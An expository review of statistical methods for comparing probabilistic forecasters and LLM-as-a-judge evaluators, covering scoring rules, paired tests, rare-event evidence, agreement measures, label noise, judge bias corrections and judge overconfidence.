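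That conclusion is too strong. A user who follows the 0% forecast never acts, which is a mistake for anyone with a threshold below 10%. The 25% forecast leads users with thresholds between 10% and 25% to act when they shouldn't. Averaged over all thresholds with equal weight, the losses from the 25% forecast are larger, so the Brier score is right for someone who cares equally about every threshold but wrong for someone who would act at a 5% risk.

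The log score has the opposite fault for some purposes. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that under this score it is "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to an extremely improbable event that then happens. A single such forecast puts a model last, however good the rest of its record. The earthquake paper suggests that the log score may be the right choice for systems that raise an alarm when a probability crosses a threshold, because overconfidence could put lives at risk. It considers the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

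### Why the usual test favours the less cautious forecaster

*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) studies a similar problem with forecasts of extreme values. A 99% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome 99% of the time. The usual score for an interval is its width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. When the outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in width, which was known in advance. Only outcomes outside at least one interval, called exceedances, provide new information about which forecaster is better.

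The number of exceedances is therefore the effective sample size, even when all the questions are independent. Ten thousand 99% intervals produce only about a hundred exceedances. In Coelho's simulations, an anytime-valid method typically needed between 126 and 237 exceedances to identify the better forecaster. That number hardly changed with the exceedance rate, so when exceedances were a tenth as common, the method needed about ten times as many forecasts.

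The Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the forecaster with the narrower intervals when few outcomes fall outside the forecast intervals. That forecaster gains a little on almost every question, and the sample may contain too few of its large losses to estimate the average score difference or its variability accurately. Coelho simulated pairs of forecasters with equal expected scores, each making 250 forecasts with 99% intervals. The test should have wrongly favoured each side 2.5% of the time. It favoured the narrower intervals 12.0% of the time when outcomes followed a normal distribution and 18.6% when extreme outcomes were more common. In every simulated setting, it favoured the wider intervals at most 2.8% of the time.

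The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction hardly helped, because it adjusts for a small sample but not for lopsided score differences. A bootstrap version of the test worked better. It uses the t-statistics from the resamples to set a separate threshold for each side. Its false-alarm rate in favour of the narrower intervals was at most 3.6% in every setting except the one with the fewest exceedances, where it was 6.4%.

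Coelho then compared six risk models on seven stock indices. The models forecast the next day's 2.5% value at risk and the average loss on days when losses exceed it. He tested each pair of models in separate 250-day windows and checked each significant result against the ranking on all the remaining days.

| Significant results that favoured | Share contradicted on the remaining days |
|---|---|
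| The less cautious model | 18.4% |
| The more cautious model | 6.9% |

Nearly three quarters of the significant results favoured the less cautious model. The gap of 11.5 percentage points between the two rows has a wide 95% interval, from 1.7 to 19.7, because the same market crises affect many of the tests. The bootstrap version reduced the figures to 12.9% and 9.5%. A contradicted result isn't always wrong, since the remaining days are also a limited sample and which model is better could have changed.

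### What carries over to yes/no events

Coelho's theorems are about intervals, quantiles (values that the outcome should exceed with a stated probability) and average extreme losses. They do not cover probabilities of yes/no events, but simple algebra shows that the same mechanism applies. If the event does not happen, the difference between two Brier scores is

d = f_A² − f_B²

Anyone can calculate this before the outcome is known, and it always favours the lower forecast. If the event happens, d changes by −2(f_A − f_B), which favours the higher forecast. Therefore, when events are rare, most of the evidence comes from the few events that happen.

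In the example with 250 questions and a 1% risk, the ordinary paired test is more likely to mislead than to help. There is an 8% chance that no event happens. Every score difference then favours the bolder forecaster by the same amount, so the estimated noise is zero and the result looks like overwhelming evidence. Real forecasts vary a little, but the difference would usually still be significant. The cautious forecaster is significantly better on the Brier score only if there are at least seven events, which happens about 1% of the time. The log score requires at least six, which happens 4% of the time.

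Bootstrapping doesn't help when a sample contains no events, because every resample also contains none. The only solution is to use more questions, and the number needed grows as the risk shrinks. If the true risk were 0.1% and the bolder forecaster said 0.01%, the log score would need about 21,000 questions instead of 2,100. Either way, about 21 events would be expected.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts near 100%, where the informative cases are those in which the event did not happen. A leaderboard that compares forecasters on rare events should therefore publish the number of events that occurred alongside the number of questions. Even that number can overstate the evidence if one crisis caused several of the events.

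Coelho proves that, without an assumption about how large losses can get, no test can show that a less cautious forecast of average extreme losses is better. This result doesn't carry over to Brier scores, because they have a maximum.

### The mistake of scoring only disasters

Rare events carry most of the information, but scoring forecasters only on those events rewards the ones who overpredict them. If every case in the sample is a disaster, the best possible forecast is always 100%, so someone who predicts disaster every day gets a perfect score.

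Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating forecasts of a number. One forecaster used the available information as well as possible, another always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to the first forecaster's number, a very large exaggeration.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
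|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster was by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. This reversal is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When the available information nearly determines the outcome, the best forecaster overall is also the best on extreme outcomes.

The public often judges forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the reverse case, a pundit who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody checks the prediction in good years, and when a crisis comes, the pundit gets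 television interviews and sells books.

Giving disasters extra weight in the average is a milder form of the same mistake. Suppose the Brier score on disasters counts ten times as much as on other cases, and a forecaster believes the risk is 5%. The report with the best expected score is then

(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 34%

The elementary score also penalizes misses more than false alarms when the threshold is below 50%, but it doesn't reward exaggeration, because the user's threshold for acting matches the relative costs of the two errors.

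Comparing forecasts after grouping them by outcome is misleading for similar reasons. In the earlier example, Model A's forecasts for the 300 events that happened averaged 33%, and Model B's averaged 58%. A seems to have given too little warning, although it is perfectly calibrated and B is not. Tichy gives the example of a supermarket that checks its sales forecasts for items nobody bought that day. Every forecast above zero was too high for those items, however good the forecasting method.

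Tichy recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead, as in a reliability diagram. This test is fair because it selects cases by what the forecaster said.

To emphasize disasters when comparing forecasters, an analyst can keep all the cases and put more weight on the thresholds that matter. If users would act at a risk somewhere between 1% and 10%, the analyst can average the elementary scores over that range. This gives 0.039 for A and 0.061 for B, and the score is still proper. It doesn't distinguish between two forecasts above 10%, but these users would act on either one.

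For forecasts of a number, such as a river's height, Lerch and colleagues describe a similar method. It turns each forecast into probabilities of exceeding various levels, calculates the Brier score at each level and gives the high levels more weight. In the simulation, this method returned the best possible forecaster to first place and ranked the extremist last.

Such weights fit the score to the decision, but they don't add evidence. In a simulation with only about five observations expected in the extreme range, Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores generally had no more power than tests based on the ordinary log score, and often had less. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the difference in total log score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test can be more powerful than one based on that ratio. An analyst who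 only wants to know which of two forecasters is closer to the truth may therefore do best to use the log score on all the cases.

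## Comparing models as judges

Researchers compare judges by giving them the same items and counting how often each judge's verdicts match human labels. They don't have to wait for an event, so a test can include as many items as people can afford to label. But human labels are wrong more often than records of whether an event happened.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common formats for judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing many models pairwise takes a lot of judgments. Single-answer grading takes fewer, but its scores tend to shift more when the judge model changes.

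### McNemar's test

Suppose judges A and B each give a verdict on the same 500 items.

| | B matches the label | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 370 | 40 |
| A does not | 30 | 60 |

A agrees with the labels on 410 items (82%) and B on 400 (80%). On 430 items the judges are both right or both wrong, which tells us nothing about who is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 70. If the judges are equally good, each of those items is as likely to favour A as B, so

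z = (40 − 30) / √(40 + 30) = 1.20

and p is about 0.23. A's lead is not significant. (An exact calculation, which is safer when few items separate the judges, gives about 0.28.) This is the paired test for forecasters applied to score differences of −1, 0 and 1. An unpaired test of the same two percentages would give p = 0.42.

The p-value depends on how many items each judge alone got right, not just on the two percentages. If A alone was right on ten items and B alone on none, A would still lead by 82% to 80%, but p would be 0.002. If those counts were 100 and 90, the lead would be the same, but p would be 0.47. A publisher should therefore report both counts. If exactly one judge is right as often as in the table, detecting a true gap of two points with 80% power takes about 2,700 independent items.

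### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the raters would reach if each kept its own share of "acceptable" verdicts but assigned them at random. The table shows a judge that accepts 80% of acceptable answers and rejects 80% of unacceptable ones.

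| Share of answers that are acceptable | Judge's agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement of a judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 55% | 0.56 | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% | 0.35 | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 74% | 0.22 | 95% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row, yet its kappa falls by almost two thirds, so kappas are not comparable between datasets with different shares of each label. Raw agreement is a worse measure. When 90% of answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything scores ten points higher on it than this one, although it would never catch an unsafe answer.

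Reporting the judge's two success rates separately is more informative. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. Their sum minus one, called Youden's J, is 0.6 in every row and zero for the judge that accepts everything. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agrees with an earlier paper that J is the right measure for choosing a judge, because it doesn't depend on what share of the answers are acceptable. However, J gives the two error rates equal weight, so specificity is more useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad answers.

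### When the labels are wrong

If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then on yes/no items

Measured agreement = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

Errors of this kind pull every judge towards 50% and shrink the gaps between judges.

| Wrong labels | Judge A, truly 90% accurate | Judge B, truly 85% accurate | Measured gap | Items needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 1× |
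| 10% | 82% | 78% | 4 points | about 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 71% | 3 points | about 2.8× |

More items can make up for random label errors, but they make matters worse when a judge shares the labellers' mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Judge A is truly right on 900 items and makes its mistakes independently of the labellers, so it matches 820 labels. Judge B is right on only 850 items, but it shares 80 of its 150 mistakes with the labellers, so it matches 910 labels. The less accurate judge leads by nine points, which is at least 5.5 standard errors under McNemar's test. B would lead if it shared more than 35 of the labellers' 100 mistakes.

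When a model supplies the labels, a judge's score can easily reflect agreement with that model rather than accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories used to test a judge, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. The benchmark JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by using pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong.

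### Whether a model can replace a human annotator

Even a careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority label, so an agreement rate of 80% may be poor on one task and as good as any human's on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the model with individual human annotators, and needs at least three of them.

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the left-out person's does.
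2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Run a paired test of whether the model's share exceeds the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of model labels.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

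Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This choice can decide the result. If the model matches better on 15 of 100 items, the person matches better on 20, and they tie on 65, the person's share is 85% and the model's is 80%. The model then succeeds against this annotator with the expert margin (p = 0.007 before correction) but fails with the crowd-worker margin (p = 0.20). Success therefore doesn't mean that the model is as good as the person.

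Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose between two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of experts 68% of the time, but with a plain prompt it didn't succeed against any of the three individually. Comparing chatbot answers is a typical job for an AI judge, so this failure matters more than a success on one of the other datasets.

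The test requires the same annotators to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks how agreement among the three changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several annotators and missing labels. A model passes if there is enough evidence that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%.

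Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt. With each model's best prompt for each dataset, they passed in 95 (47%), but chance inflates this figure because it takes the best of up to five attempts. One dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a check of the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

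Passing the test means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of human preferences between AI outputs were below that level. A model may be a fair substitute for a person on such tasks, but the judgments of both are unreliable.

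### Errors that more items do not average out

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. If two models write equally good answers, a judge that picks at random on a fifth of the items still gives each model a win rate of about 50%. But if the judge belongs to the same family as one of the models and reverses a tenth of the verdicts that should have gone against that model, its win rate rises to 55%. This false lead equals one standard error after 100 comparisons and ten standard errors after 10,000.

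Repeating the judging doesn't help with systematic error either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, rerunning an unchanged set of tests typically changed the result by at most one case. That is good evidence of low random error, but a judge that always prefers the longer answer would be just as consistent.

A judge's preference for answers in a particular position is the easiest bias to remove. If the organiser shuffles the order, each model comes first half the time, and the preference becomes random error. Judging every pair in both orders reduces that error. Neither step removes a preference for long answers or for answers from the judge's own model family, because those features stay with the answer in either position.

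*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats all such biases as miscalibration within a group. For example, when one answer comes from the judge's own model family, the judge might give it a 70% chance of being preferred, while people prefer such answers only 55% of the time. The judge then has a family bias of 15 points. The method learns corrections from human-labelled comparisons. It can correct biases that nobody has named if its numerical summary of the text captures the pattern of errors, but its guarantee is stronger for biases that the analyst lists. The paper reports better calibration within groups and better predictions on benchmark data. Because the target is human preference, the method does not correct any bias toward long answers that people share.

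A judge that agrees with most of the labels can still have a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by ten points and understate another's by ten. Without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank only models more than 20 points apart.

A judge can reverse the ranking of two models that are both better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and researchers use its answers as the key. Two models get all of those questions right. On the remaining 20%, the first model is right half the time and the second three quarters of the time, so their true scores are 90% and 95%. But the key is wrong on those questions, so correct answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked correct. The measured scores are therefore 90%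 and 85%. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly with the judge's, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, to mark ten leading models on the knowledge test MMLU, the ranking changed substantially.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula from epidemiology corrects the share of answers that it passes:

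Corrected pass rate = (measured pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to model judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, J is 0.6. When half of a model's answers are acceptable, this judge passes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of them. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6 = 50%, which is the true rate. Without the correction, this judge overrates every model whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates every model above that. The uncorrected pass rates also shrink a true gap of five points between two models to three.

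The correction has a price, because the analyst has to estimate both rates from human labels:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the measured pass rate, θ the corrected one, n the number of answers judged, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The analyst estimates q₁ from m₁ acceptable answers and q₀ from m₀ unacceptable ones. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers and people label 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable ones. The raw pass rate is wrong by 10 points, even though its margin is only ±3. The corrected rate has a margin of about ±10 points, which would only shrink to ±9 with an unlimited number of judged answers.

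If people had instead labelled 200 of the model's answers directly, the margin would have been ±7 points. At a true pass rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity beats direct labelling only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

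The formula remains valid when the share of acceptable answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. But those rates can differ between the models being compared. Fiedler had Mistral Large mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
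|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 points | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts favour the wrong model, and the shared correction makes the error much larger because it divides by a small J. PPI++, a form of "prediction-powered inference", starts from the correct labels for some of each model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust their average:

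Estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

PPI++ gives a poor judge less weight (λ), so the judge's errors have little effect on the estimate. Here it picks the right model, but its confidence interval still does not contain the true difference.

Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. These checks can reveal a bad comparison, as they do in biology, but passing them doesn't prove that a comparison is sound. On mathematics questions, the models' J values did not differ significantly and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, yet the raw and shared-correction estimates both showed Gemma significantly behind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers.

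### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that a judge can contribute once an analyst has removed its bias. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then, however many verdicts the judge gives, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the evaluated model's own accuracy (and is at least 50%). In that case 500 human labels and an unlimited supply of verdicts are worth at most 1,000 human labels.

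A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% saves less labelling for a model that is right 90% of the time than for one that is right half the time. For the weaker model, ρ² is 0.64, so each label is as informative as 2.8 labels without the judge. For the stronger model, ρ² is 0.39, so each label is as informative as only 1.6 labels without the judge.

The measured savings factor was mostly below the limit of two. On MMLU, when judges gave plain verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below two for every model. Letting the judge state probabilities helped, but not enough to exceed two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the limit is proven for any judge that is no better than the model it judges. To avoid the limit, evaluators need to find tasks where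 checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

### Overconfident judges

A judge that states how sure it is of each verdict is forecasting whether the verdict matches the label. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models this way on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have received by stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every verdict. This score equals the uncertainty term in the Murphy decomposition.

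| Judge | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Twelve of the 14 models, including the last four in the table, would have scored better by giving the same confidence for every verdict, because their miscalibration exceeded their resolution. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest exception, with resolution exceeding miscalibration by about 0.05. It had the best Brier score, although Qwen3 was more accurate by two verdicts out of 350. McNemar's test would give a p-value of at least 0.5 for that difference in accuracy, however the two models' verdicts overlapped.

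The size of the overconfidence is uncertain. One model scored 20% on this two-way choice, where guessing would give 50%, so the scoring probably counted more than wrong picks as failures, such as missing answers or verdicts that changed with the order of the options. If so, a model's confidence in a single pick would look inflated even if it were calibrated. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

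Tian and colleagues propose a measure called the TH-Score, which multiplies the share of verdicts with extreme confidence by a function of their accuracy. It rewards overconfidence, the fault it is meant to detect. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9.9, but it would have scored 15.4 with the same accuracy if it had claimed 99% confidence in every verdict. The Brier and log scores do not reward overconfidence, because they are strictly proper.

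According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), if a judge were well calibrated, developers could have people review only its low-confidence verdicts. If it were overconfident, too many errors would go unreviewed.

Recalibration on labelled items can reduce this risk on similar items. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested whether a correction learned on one task works on another. It also cites ConfidenceBench, a 2026 benchmark that applies proper scores to the probabilities frontier models state.

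### Whether model labels preserve significant differences

Researchers who use a judge to compare other systems need its labels to support the same conclusions as human labels. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) checked this for search engines in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used five years of data from TREC, an evaluation programme in which people label the documents that are relevant to each search topic. People had labelled between 43 and 82 topics a year, and GPT-4 had labelled between 146 and 618 others. They ran a paired test on every pair of search systems with each set of labels, using two measures of search quality.

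| Pairs of systems | Significant with all of GPT-4's topics | Significant with as many topics as people labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Significant with human labels | 80–98% | 68–94% |
| Not significant with human labels | 54–94% | 36–72% |

Otero and colleagues call the second row false positives and conclude that model labels are biased towards finding differences, but the data don't establish this. A pair that failed the test with human labels may still differ, because tests on 43 to 82 topics have limited power. GPT-4 also labelled different topics from those people labelled. Suppose every pair truly differed and each test had a 50% chance of detecting it. Half of the pairs that weren't significant with human labels would then be significant on a new set of topics, even with perfect labels. A fair check would compare human and model labels on the same topics, or measure how often test results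 from two sets of human-labelled topics disagree.

The study shows that two rankings can correlate highly overall and still disagree about the top systems. The usual rank correlation between the human-based and GPT-based rankings was between 0.62 and 0.90. A measure weighted toward the first few places ranged from 0.11 to 0.97, and some systems moved by more than 40 places. The different topics may also explain part of these differences.

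### Which judge studies report paired uncertainty

Recent studies use paired methods more often to compare a judge with people than to compare two judges. Calderon and colleagues pair the model with each annotator, and Omar and colleagues pair the human panel with the mixed one. But both rank judges by an average score, and their main tables give no interval for the difference between two judges. Tian and colleagues' table also lists single values. Fiedler resamples paired items, but his intervals are for the difference between the models being judged.

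Other 2026 papers acknowledge that they lack such tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports pass rates from single runs and warns readers not to treat any result as significant. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compares results on a sample of 1,100 items with published results for the full test set, so the comparison isn't paired, and the paper calls it indicative. It also examines 22 subsets of its data without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

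Judge studies could fix this with less work than forecasting leaderboards would need. Each judge has already given a verdict on every item, so a publisher only needs to count the items each judge won.
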